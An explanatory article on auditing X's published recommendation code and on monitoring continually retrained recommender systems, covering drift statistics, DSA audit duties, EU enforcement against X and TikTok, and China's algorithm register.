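At the first release, Elon Musk promised that anyone could work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. Critics disagreed, and one quoted in Fortune (2023) called the release "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo". In CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Sol Messing judged the code authentic as far as anyone could tell, but heavily redacted and incomplete. Messing did find some weights in a companion repository, where a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, or 150 times as much if the post's author reacted to the reply.

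Musk also said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours. The old repository has had two substantive updates since then, in July 2023 and September 2025. PPC Land (2026) reported that Musk promised a release every four weeks for the new repository, but the May release came almost four months after the January one.

### Walking backwards from the timeline

Bekavac and Mayer audited the old repository as it stood after the September 2025 update. It has about 615,000 lines of code spread over dozens of services, too many to read from the beginning. They started from the finished timeline and worked back towards its causes:

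1. List the components that X describes as live or recently changed, such as the use of Grok.
2. Begin with the code that assembles the timeline and follow its connections to each of these components.
3. Check whether the product still uses the component, and set it aside if not.
4. Trace every piece of information the component uses to its origin, until the trail ends inside the repository or leaves it.
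5. Classify the component by how much of it a reader can inspect, and record each missing part as a *dead-end*.

Step 3 is a *live-code check*. The 2025 version of the For You product registers a single top-level pipeline, so the check counts any code that this pipeline never reaches as unused. It relies on the connections in the published files, and X's servers may be set up differently.

The 2025 update left three pipelines from 2023 in the repository, and their files contain 36 references to parameters that are no longer defined anywhere. The July 2023 version defines all 36, so they are leftovers from an incomplete clean-up, not settings that X is hiding. They include 17 old ranking weights and the settings for filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links. An auditor who skipped the check in step 3 could have accused X of concealing how it suppresses competitors, based on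 code that the published product no longer runs.

### Four tiers of inspectability

For the code that passed the check, Bekavac and Mayer use four tiers.

| Tier | What a reader can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The rule and its numbers | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| Parameter-dependent | The rule, but X can set the numbers elsewhere | The factor that lowers posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, 0.75 by default |
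| Interface only | That the system asks for a result, and what form the result takes | The component that attaches Grok's labels to a post |
| Opaque | A name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which can qualify for extra routes into feeds |

The reputation formula is 130 + 5.21 × ln(r), rounded and kept between 0 and 100. Here r is the account's PageRank, a measure of its standing in the network of who follows whom. An account with an r of 0.0001 gets 82, and one with an r of 0.00001 gets 70. Another rule lowers the score of accounts that follow many more people than follow them.

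People outside X can fully inspect this component and calculate that a tenfold drop in r lowers the score by 12 points. They can't tell how much that changes the timeline, because in the 2025 code the score affects the timeline only as an input to a ranking model that X has not released.

### One reply's route through the pipeline

Bekavac and Mayer illustrate how the tiers combine with the example of a reply that X's system might show to someone who doesn't follow its author. The author has a blue checkmark, which X sells through its Premium subscription.

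1. *Retrieval.* A service merges posts from about 35 sources outside the viewer's network. The code shows the sources, but X's settings determine which ones run.
2. *Early filters.* The reply must be less than 48 hours old, and the viewer must not have seen it already. These rules are fully inspectable.
3. *Added data.* Outside services supply the author's checkmark status, a score for how well the reply suits the viewer and, if X has switched them on, Grok's labels.
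4. *Ranking.* A model called Navi, which is not in the release, predicts 15 kinds of engagement. Their weighted sum is the base score. The code then multiplies it by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply. This leaves 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 of the base score.
5. *Later filters.* Four optional filters remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violent.
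6. *Mixing.* The system combines the ranked posts with about twenty other modules, such as advertisements and suggested accounts.

If the reply had a base score of 0.40, the two factors would reduce it to 0.225, just below an original post that scored 0.23 and came from a followed account. But both factors are defaults, and X may use other values.

A bigger problem is that all 30 ranking weights in the 2025 code default to zero. With those defaults, the weighted sum that gives each post its base score is always zero, and multiplying it by 0.5625 doesn't change that. The published code therefore shows how X adds up its predictions but can't be used to rank posts.

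The code limits the weight for a report to between −20,000 and 0, so a higher predicted chance of a report can never help a post. But 22 of the 30 weights can take any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so their limits don't show whether an action counts for or against a post. An option, off by default, multiplies the weights by a random amount that depends on the user and the day. If X turned it on, two people could have had different ranking formulas on the same day.

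### Thirteen dead-ends

The audit found 13 dead-ends in code that passed the live-code check. They fall roughly into four groups.

| Group | What is missing | What nobody outside can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Models and scores | Navi; an alternative ranking model called Phoenix; the services behind the interest-similarity scores; the data and settings behind the reputation score | How a post gets its predicted probabilities |
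| Grok | The system that produces the labels; the label definitions; the topic codes | What makes a post "spam" |
| Lists and products | The source of the evergreen table; the contents of an evergreen video index; the source of the gold, grey and legacy checkmarks; the code for a video carousel | Which posts and accounts get special treatment, and why |
| Settings | The 30 weights in use; the switches for Grok, Phoenix and other components | What X rewards, and which parts run at all |

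The settings are secret only because X hasn't published them, and a list of numbers would remove those two dead ends. Publishing Navi would help less. Researchers could run it and measure its behaviour, but it is a large network, and even X's engineers can't tell why it produces the outputs it does.

X's treatment of the blue checkmark was once a visible rule in the code but now depends on such a network. In March 2023, the code multiplied a checkmarked user's post scores by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 pipeline drops those multipliers and makes the checkmark an input to Navi instead. Readers of the code can't tell whether the checkmark raises a post's score, lowers it or makes no difference, but someone with access to the model could find out by scoring the same posts with the checkmark switched on and off.

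When Grok's labels are switched on, the system can mark each post as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label is used only for metrics and doesn't affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found no ranking rule, filter or model input in the release that uses it. If another switch is on, the system also logs how many posts of each kind it showed to each user, and services outside the release could read those logs. The published code therefore supports X's comment, but it can't show whether the rest of the system uses the label.

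### When a language model makes the judgement

The four Grok filters are easy to read. The spam filter, for example, in effect removes any post that Grok has labelled as spam. It is harder to tell how Grok chooses the label. If a gardener posted a link to the same seed exchange in twenty conversations, some people would call it spam and others would call it helpful. Grok's label depends on its instructions and training, and neither is in the old repository. The release doesn't define "low quality" or "slop" either.

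A label's name may be misleading. In an example from Bekavac and Mayer, Meta's AI agent Muse is told that certain web addresses are on a "safety blocklist". The list includes the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press, according to files that a third party posted online. The word "safety" doesn't explain why these news organizations would be blocked.

The judgements of earlier systems were hidden too. The old repository contains training code for a 2023 abuse classifier, including the network's design and its eight labels, but not its trained weights or training data. Bekavac and Mayer put it in the interface-only tier. They see the loss of repeatability as new. A researcher with access to the old classifier could have given it the same post twice and got the same answer, while a language model may label the same post spam one day and acceptable the next.

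X's system limits this problem by labelling each post once and storing the result. An auditor therefore needs the stored labels as well as the prompts and the model. Engineers can also remove some of the randomness by setting a language model to always choose its most probable next word, but they can't prevent labels from changing when X replaces Grok with a newer version.

Stored labels would also let an auditor measure Grok's errors without understanding how it works. The auditor could mix 500 posts labelled as spam with 500 others and ask people to judge them without seeing the labels. If people judged 75 of the spam-labelled posts legitimate, 15 per cent of the spam labels would be wrong by their standard. Repeating the test for different languages or political views would show whether Grok wrongly labels some groups' posts more often. The audit would not explain why Grok made these mistakes,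 but a user whose post vanished might care more about how often they happen.

### What the August 2026 release added

Bekavac and Mayer did not examine the new repository, so their 13 dead-ends can't simply be checked against it one by one, but the two can still be compared by kind of gap.

The May release already let outsiders run the whole process from retrieval to ranking. It included a small version of Phoenix, the main ranking model in the new repository. This version had two layers and embeddings of 256 numbers. X also added Grox, a service that detects spam, sorts posts into categories and enforces rules, but still did not publish the ranking weights.

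On 13 August X published them. According to Antipov, the release also contained the code for filtering posts, scoring spam and abuse, and training and running Phoenix. In January, the README for *Phoenix* (2026) had described its contents as example code. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which reproduces part of a TechCrunch report, puts the codebase at 10 to 15 times its previous size.

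| Kind of gap | Old repository, September 2025 | New repository, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking weights | All zero by default | Published |
| Filtering rules | Partly visible, with Grok's filters off by default | Much more complete |
| Trained ranking model | Missing | Training code and a small model, but not the model that X runs |
| Language-model judgements | Labels visible, prompts missing | Output fields visible, prompts missing |
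| Proof that X runs this code | None | None |

Publishing the weights closed the most obvious gap. In 2023 a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, and in August 2026 ten times as much. These weights alone don't show whether replies now matter less, because they multiply predictions from different models. If the new model gives replies three times the probability that the old one did, and likes the same probability, replies matter slightly more than before, relative to likes.

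The filtering code shows what a label does, but often not when someone applies it. Antipov found a label called "for emergency use only", which puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the home feed. The code alone doesn't define what counts as an emergency. A filter for Brazil's 2026 elections is better documented. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that the programmers quoted the relevant law just above the rule, so a reader can compare the rule with the law.

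X also began testing a tool called Under the Hood, which lets some users download a summary of the labels that may have limited their reach over the past month. *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* (Washenko, 2026) reports that in September X added notices for posts whose visibility it had reduced because of local laws. The gardener could learn from Under the Hood that a spam label existed, but would also need to know what X means by spam to contest it.

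The largest remaining gap is the model that X runs. Outsiders can train their own Phoenix, but the August release supplies artificial data for this, and a network trained on different data makes different predictions. They can use the small model to test whether adding a football video to a user's history raises the scores of other football posts, but not whether X's model responds the same way.

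### Does X run the code it publishes?

Published code can be genuine but incomplete. A separate service might raise one account's posts after the published code has ranked them, and the repository wouldn't show it. One Slashdot commenter expected the new code to be broadly accurate but to omit the "levers" that someone can pull on the live system. Gregor Wiedemann of Leibniz-HBI says that earlier versions of the code openly showed a preference for Musk's posts. Even if the new code contains no explicit preference, the system could still have one, because a trained model can favour an author without any line of code that names them.

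In July 2026, Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the published code matches the running system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The August release covered the For You feed. Hutchinson pointed out in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (2026) that X's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

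A convincing check would involve running the published code as well as reading it. Reviewers could pick real requests at random, obtain the recorded inputs and the model in use at the time, run the code and compare the resulting feed with the one the user received. If a hidden rule changed 1 per cent of feeds, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. If it changed one feed in 100,000, the same sample would almost certainly miss it. Reviewers who suspected a rule about particular accounts would do better to choose requests that involved those accounts.

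X would also have to supply honest records. Reviewers could test this by comparing some of the records with feeds that volunteers saved through a browser extension.

### What X has reason to withhold

The most common argument for secrecy is that people will game the system. Publishing even the weights carries some of this risk. Someone who learns that copying a link has a weight of 20 can ask followers to copy links, and the model may come to predict more copying for that author's posts. But publication also helps ordinary users. The Knight First Amendment Institute observed in 2023 that people could learn from the large negative weights that they could improve their feeds by marking posts they didn't want.

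Publishing the code can also discourage some attacks. According to Antipov's description of a comment in the August code, the ranking system counts a report only if the post appeared in the reporting user's home feed. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should therefore have little effect on the post's ranking. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that mass reports might still influence moderation or other systems outside the formula.

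The argument is much stronger for spam detection. With the exact prompt and cut-off, a spammer could rewrite a message on a private computer until it passed, without X seeing the failed attempts. Keeping the prompt secret conflicts with the gardener's interest in knowing the criteria, but X could still publish a plain definition of spam, some examples and the measured error rate.

Trade secrecy looks like a weaker reason for withholding material, at least for X. The company has already given competitors its weights and training code, and a rival would still lack X's users and their data. Trade secrecy could be a stronger reason for a company whose ranking method is its main advantage. Bekavac and Mayer accept that any large platform will keep some material private to protect trade secrets and security, but note that outsiders can't judge from a partial release whether an omission was justified.

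Security is a better reason to delay publishing code than to keep it secret permanently. Attackers can search published code for flaws, so it makes sense to check for flaws before publishing it. After publication, outsiders can report flaws too, and X has said it will consider changes they submit.

Protecting users' privacy is also a good reason not to publish the trained model. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that the model keeps a lasting numerical representation of each user. Anyone who obtained these representations might be able to infer sensitive traits from them, as Amazon's researchers warned about shoppers' embeddings. Vetted auditors could instead test the model on X's computers, for example by switching the checkmark on and off, and publish only the results.

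Two of Bekavac and Mayer's requests raise none of these difficulties. They ask X to mark which published code is live and to number its releases to match the versions of the system it runs. Marking a file from 2023 as no longer in use would tell a spammer almost nothing useful, but it could save an auditor weeks of investigating a rule that X has already dropped.

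## Monitoring a recommender that keeps changing

Even if X published its whole system, the release would describe the system only as it was on the day of publication. X changed its ranking weights within months of publishing them, and retraining changes a model's learned parameters far more often than engineers change its settings. Anyone who wants to know whether a recommender still behaves acceptably has to keep measuring it.

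### What a monitor needs

A monitor needs a quantity to measure, an expected range, a measurement schedule, and someone who acts when the quantity leaves the range. For example, a video app might measure the daily share of its recommendations that are about weight loss. If the share normally stays between 1.8 and 2.2 per cent, the app could alert an engineer when it reaches 2.5 per cent. The engineer also needs permission to restore last week's model, because otherwise the alert identifies the problem without giving anyone a way to correct it.

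### A model that never stops training

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, describe a recommender system at ByteDance that keeps training while people use it. They built it because of *concept drift*, which means that the patterns in the data change over time. Languages change slowly, but someone interested in one topic may have moved on to another a minute later. The system works in a loop:

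1. It logs what users do, and separately logs the features that the model received for each recommendation.
2. A program matches each action to its features, which produces a training example.
3. A training copy of the model learns from the examples as they arrive.
4. The system sends the changed numbers to the serving copy, which makes the recommendations.

The models take up several terabytes, too much to send to the live service every few minutes, so Monolith sends only the embeddings that have changed. If 100,000 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each change in a minute, the update is about 400 megabytes. The dense layers change more slowly, and Monolith sends them once a day, when few people are using the service. The live model therefore combines embeddings that are a few minutes old with dense layers that can be almost a day old.

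Monolith also saves a snapshot of the training servers once a day in case one fails. An engineer who wants to explain a recommendation may have only the snapshots from before and after it, and neither is likely to match the model that made the recommendation.

Frequent updates improve predictions. Using public data on advertising clicks, Liu and colleagues measured the chance that a model scores a clicked advertisement above an unclicked one. It was about 79.4 per cent without updates, 79.66 per cent with updates every five hours and 79.80 per cent with updates every half hour. In a week-long live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continuous training improved the same measure by 14 to 18 per cent on each day. A company that sees such gains is unlikely to retrain less often to make monitoring easier.

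More recent systems also change quickly, such as Meta's RankGraph-2 with its three-hourly graph.

### How retraining weakens a monitor

The measured quantity often depends on a second model. To count weight-loss videos, the app needs a classifier that recognises them. Suppose 2.5 per cent of recommended videos are about weight loss and the classifier detects 80 per cent of them, so the monitor shows 2.0 per cent. If a new version of the classifier detects 90 per cent, the monitor shows 2.25 per cent even though the feed hasn't changed. Engineers can detect this by running both versions on the same videos for a few days.

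Setting the expected range is also hard. Liu and colleagues report that the accuracy of a live model varied from day to day because of concept drift, so some variation is normal. If the app compares each day only with the day before, it can miss a slow change, such as a share that grows by 1 per cent of its value every day and doubles in 70 days. A fixed range would catch this, but one set in November might also trigger an alert every January, when many people start diets. Using both comparisons catches more problems but also produces more false alarms.

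Measuring more often doesn't help when the outcome arrives late. Someone may take several days to buy a product they saw in a recommendation, and Monolith stores the features on disk until then. If the system updates embeddings once a minute, it makes 4,320 updates in three days. By the time a complaint or a returned product reveals a problem, engineers may not be able to tell which update caused it.

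Restoring an old model may not be enough to fix the problem. The logs still contain people's responses to the faulty feed, and the restored model will learn from those responses unless somebody removes them. If the faulty feed showed some users hundreds of weight-loss videos, their histories now suggest a strong interest in weight loss.

### When the average stays the same

A *drift statistic* measures how much a set of data has changed. One common choice is the population stability index, or PSI:

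PSI = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

By convention, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. These thresholds come from credit scoring, and there is no particular reason to think they suit video feeds.

Suppose a million people each see 100 videos a day. After an update, the app shows far more weight-loss videos to 10,000 of them and slightly fewer to everyone else.

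| Group | Users | Weight-loss videos before | Weight-loss videos after | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who recently watched diet videos | 10,000 | 5% | 54.5% | 1.5 |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 2% | 1.5% | 0.001 |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 2.03% | 2.03% | 0 |

The small group gets 495,000 more weight-loss videos a day and everyone else gets 495,000 fewer, so the overall share stays the same. With two categories, weight loss and everything else, the small group's PSI is 0.495 × ln(10.9) + (−0.495) × ln(0.479), or about 1.5. The PSI for all users together is zero. Even if the other 990,000 people's recommendations had not changed, the overall share would have risen only to about 2.5 per cent.

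Server failures in Monolith can also cause losses that are hard to detect. In its designers' example, 1,000 servers hold the data of 15 million daily users, and about one server fails every ten days. Each failure loses up to a day's updates for about 15,000 people. The designers judged this acceptable because it affects so few users, but for the same reason it would barely change a measure of overall accuracy.

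Platforms can set alerts for separate groups, such as speakers of each language or users under 18. But the 10,000 people in the table may differ in age and language and share only their recent viewing. An alert based on the number of extreme feeds would detect them without a list of groups. For example, the number of users for whom more than 30 of 100 videos were about weight loss could jump from almost zero to nearly 10,000. This method requires the app to know which subject to count. For subjects that nobody has thought of, the app could count users whose consecutive videos have unusually similar embeddings.

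More alerts mean more false alarms. A normally distributed measurement falls more than three standard deviations from its average by chance about 0.27 per cent of the time. A company that checks 1,000 combinations of group and subject once a day can expect two or three false alarms a day, and about 65 if it checks every hour. It could wait for two breaches in a row before alerting anyone, but with daily checks the 10,000 people would then spend another day with the same feed.

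### Live tests and held-out users

In an *A/B test*, a company randomly gives some users a new version of the recommender and compares them with users who keep the old one. If both versions keep training during the test, it compares two ways of training rather than two fixed models, and the winning version will have changed again by the following week.

These tests can also miss changes that affect small groups. If 10,000 people out of a million try the new version, only about 100 of them will have recently watched diet videos. A rise from 5 to 54.5 per cent would be obvious only if someone looked at those 100 people separately, and a small rise among so few people could easily be due to chance.

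A *held-out group* of users keeps an old version for months while everyone else gets one change after another. Comparing the two groups can reveal effects too small to show up in individual tests. If each of 20 changes raises the share of weight-loss videos by 2 per cent of its current value, the total rise is 49 per cent. However, the old version may get worse as tastes change and its training data go out of date, which may account for part of the difference.

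Withholding a change from a control group is harder to justify when the change is meant to protect users. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that TikTok withheld changes designed to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10 per cent of its users. An internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, found that the group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This doesn't establish that the changes would have saved him. But a platform with hundreds of millions of users could have measured their effect with a control group far smaller than a tenth of its users.

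### What European law requires

Users can't see most of these measurements, so they depend on the company to make them and act on them. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes some of this a legal duty. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with over 45 million monthly users in the EU (European Commission, *The Digital Services Act*). Bekavac and Mayer summarise most of the articles that matter for recommenders, and *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) also describes the independent audit.

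| Article | What the platform must do | Difficulty when the model keeps changing |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the recommender's main parameters in plain language | "Videos you have watched" stays true however much the model changes |
| 34 | Assess risks to health, minors, elections and fundamental rights every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on them | Routine retraining may not count as a new feature |
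| 35 | Reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures | A measure that works in spring may not work in autumn |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit at least once a year | The audit describes a period that is already over |
| 38 | Offer at least one feed that doesn't use profiling | It does nothing for people who keep the personalised feed |
| 40 | Give regulators and approved researchers access to data | The company may no longer have the version they want to study |

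Regulators can also demand that a large platform explain the design and logic of its recommender. The DSA doesn't mention source code, but according to Bekavac and Mayer, nothing in the DSA's article on researchers' access excludes it.

In September 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, added detail in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*. It said that platforms should present the feed without profiling as an equal option and not nudge people towards the profiled one. While someone uses the feed without profiling, the platform should also stop collecting and processing personal data to profile them. Otherwise, a user who switched back after a month could find a feed shaped by everything they had watched in the meantime.

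In the guidelines, the board also says it "cannot be excluded" that showing someone particular content counts as a "decision" under the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, notably when it can have serious consequences for that person. The GDPR restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone. Not every recommended video is necessarily such a decision, but a long run of videos about self-harm seems a stronger candidate than a recipe.

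One part of the guidelines could make monitoring harder. Alerts for teenagers require some record of age, but the board says platforms shouldn't permanently store an age or age range that they have estimated or verified solely under the DSA's rules on minors. A platform can use the age people declare at sign-up, but its alerts will then miss children who lied about it.

### A yearly audit of a model that changes daily

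A model that gets new dense layers every day has 365 versions in a year. Suppose a fault appears at a random time and lasts ten days. If an auditor tests the model for 14 days in a row, the chance that the test overlaps with the fault is only about 6 per cent. Spreading those 14 days evenly over the year raises the chance to about 38 per cent.

The auditor could also test the company's own monitor, which runs on the other 351 days. For instance, the auditor could feed it artificial data in which 1 per cent of users change as in the weight-loss example, then record whether it raises an alert and how soon someone responds. This would be a better use of a yearly audit than examining one version of the model in detail, as long as the company doesn't weaken the monitor after the auditor leaves.

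Either approach requires a decision about what to test. The risks named in the DSA, such as harm to mental wellbeing, are too broad to measure directly. Meßmer and Degeling therefore propose building audits around *risk scenarios*:

1. *Plan.* Learn how the platform works and decide who should take part, including people whom the risk affects.
2. *Define scenarios.* State who could be harmed, how, by which part of the platform, and with what wider effect. Then choose the most important scenarios.
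3. *Measure.* Develop several possible tests for each scenario and select the best.
4. *Evaluate.* Write a report that lets others repeat the test, and recommend ways to reduce the risk.

In one example scenario, a young adult in a personal crisis sees far too much content about self-harm in a social media timeline, and the wider effect is an increase in mental health crises among young adults. The scenario has to specify the timeline because a platform usually has several recommenders. YouTube has at least six features that recommend content, including the homepage, search and autoplay.

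An auditor could monitor this scenario by measuring the share of self-harm videos in the feeds of test accounts that behave like such a user, setting a limit for that share, and repeating the test every week. Because the scenario stays the same while the model changes, the results can be compared across months and platforms. However, Meßmer and Degeling point out that proving an effect on mental health takes separate psychological or sociological research.

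Repeating old scenarios won't detect new kinds of harm, so auditors need to add scenarios over time and keep some of the old ones for comparison.

Meßmer and Degeling warn that without clear methods, the law could encourage "audit-washing", in which companies use audits to make their practices look legitimate. The risk is greater because platforms choose and pay their own auditors.

### What the published reports contain

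TikTok's 2025 risk assessment discusses the risk from "concentrated content" at length but doesn't give outsiders the means to monitor it. TikTok uses this term for videos that break no rules but may do harm when someone sees many of them. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) examined what the assessment says about this content. TikTok acknowledges that its recommendations can narrow what people see and that repeated viewing may affect their wellbeing.

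TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models meant to avoid showing several such videos in a row. The assessment doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok allows, only that the company adjusts its tolerance to the latest information. An outsider therefore can't tell when the safeguard has failed.

TikTok rates the remaining risk as medium, partly based on how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. That number doesn't measure whether dispersion works, because dispersion deals with videos that TikTok doesn't remove. The company could delete every video that breaks its rules and still show someone fifty permitted videos about sadness in a row. Isola adds that TikTok measures its user controls by how many people use them, not by how the controls change the feed.

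The ratings also cover too many risks at once. TikTok gives a single set to all "online engagement risks", which include long hours of use, repeated content and comparing oneself with others. If repeated content became much more harmful while people spent less time in the app, the combined rating might not change, just as an average over all users can hide a change in one group.

The 2026 reports are now coming out. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, write that the reports compare companies' performance with the systemic risks set out in the law, but don't address whether companies keep their users safe. In the filings of 12 services, they traced four topics that aren't specific to recommenders: the EU's guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI and scams.

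Auditors can be strict with the companies that pay them. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row because Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site. The auditor rejected Pornhub's argument that verification would create privacy risks and push people towards less safe sites. But anyone can check whether a website verifies ages, whereas an auditor needs measurements from many feeds over a long period to find out how often a feed repeats videos about sadness.

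Large numbers in the reports can also be hard to interpret. TikTok says it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to 31 March 2026, about 70 per cent of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir note that it is unclear whether this was all the AI-generated video on the platform. TikTok would have found nearly all of it if the true total was 80 million, but only about a tenth if it was 750 million. The figure was also eight months old when they wrote about it.

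### Enforcement against X and TikTok

In December 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, fined X €120 million, the first fine under the law. The Commission considered X's paid blue checkmark deceptive, and also objected to shortcomings in its public ad archive and obstacles for researchers seeking public data. Those obstacles affect outside audits, but the decision wasn't about how X ranks posts. The Commission has also fined the shopping site AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

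Its cases against TikTok concern the recommender much more directly. According to IT-Online, the Commission opened its investigation on 19 February 2024. It has issued three sets of preliminary findings this year. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators before it decides. A final decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

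The first set of findings concerned addictive design, and the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. The Commission also found that people could easily dismiss the app's time limits and that parental controls took too much time and skill to set up, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them by every available means, according to DW.

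The second set, in July, was about children's accounts. IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that minors can make their accounts public, and that TikTok may then recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user.

In its 6 November findings on TikTok's recommender, the European Commission describes a "rabbit hole effect": the more someone interacts with one type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when it is about sadness, isolation or body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok did not properly assess this risk or do enough to reduce it. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort its platform's architecture and its commitment to safety, Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds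 on TikTok violate its digital rules*.

Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, and obtained internal documents and data. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. In their tests, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while. The button did work in the experiment with cloned accounts, but that experiment followed each account for at most 400 videos after the change, so both results may be right.

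According to Martin, one official told reporters that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". This supports judging a feed by what it shows, since a regulator can count repeated videos without being able to explain the model. But engineers can't tell from the feed alone what to change. The Commission has kept its exact methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, which also prevents outside researchers from repeating the tests.

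According to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok's algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026), the Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time as a signal, improve its controls and test its algorithm regularly. Regular testing may matter most in the long run, because only continued measurement would show whether the rabbit holes had gone. A model that no longer receives viewing time could learn much the same thing from likes, comments and repeat views.

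The investigation has also moved much more slowly than the models change. A recommender on Monolith's 2022 schedule would have replaced its dense layers about 990 times between the investigation's opening and the November findings. The Commission can still act on a pattern that persists through all those versions, but a fault that lasts two weeks will be over long before any decision.

A proposed EU law, the KIDS Act, would prohibit platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement signals. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule.

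### China's register of algorithms

China's *Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services* have regulated recommenders since March 2022. Companies must let people switch off personalised recommendations and choose or delete the tags that describe their interests. They must also regularly review their models, data and results, and may not use models that lead people into addiction or excessive spending. These rules resemble the DSA's, but the provisions also require recommenders to promote "mainstream" values, so the government can use the same oversight to control what people read.

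The main difference for monitoring is a register of algorithms. A service that can influence public opinion must file details of its algorithm, including a safety self-assessment, with the authorities within ten working days of launch. If those details change, it must update them within ten working days. When something goes wrong, officials can use the register to find out which company is responsible for a recommender. But the details are things like the algorithm's type and purpose, which daily retraining doesn't change. A recommender can therefore behave quite differently from one month to the next without a new filing.
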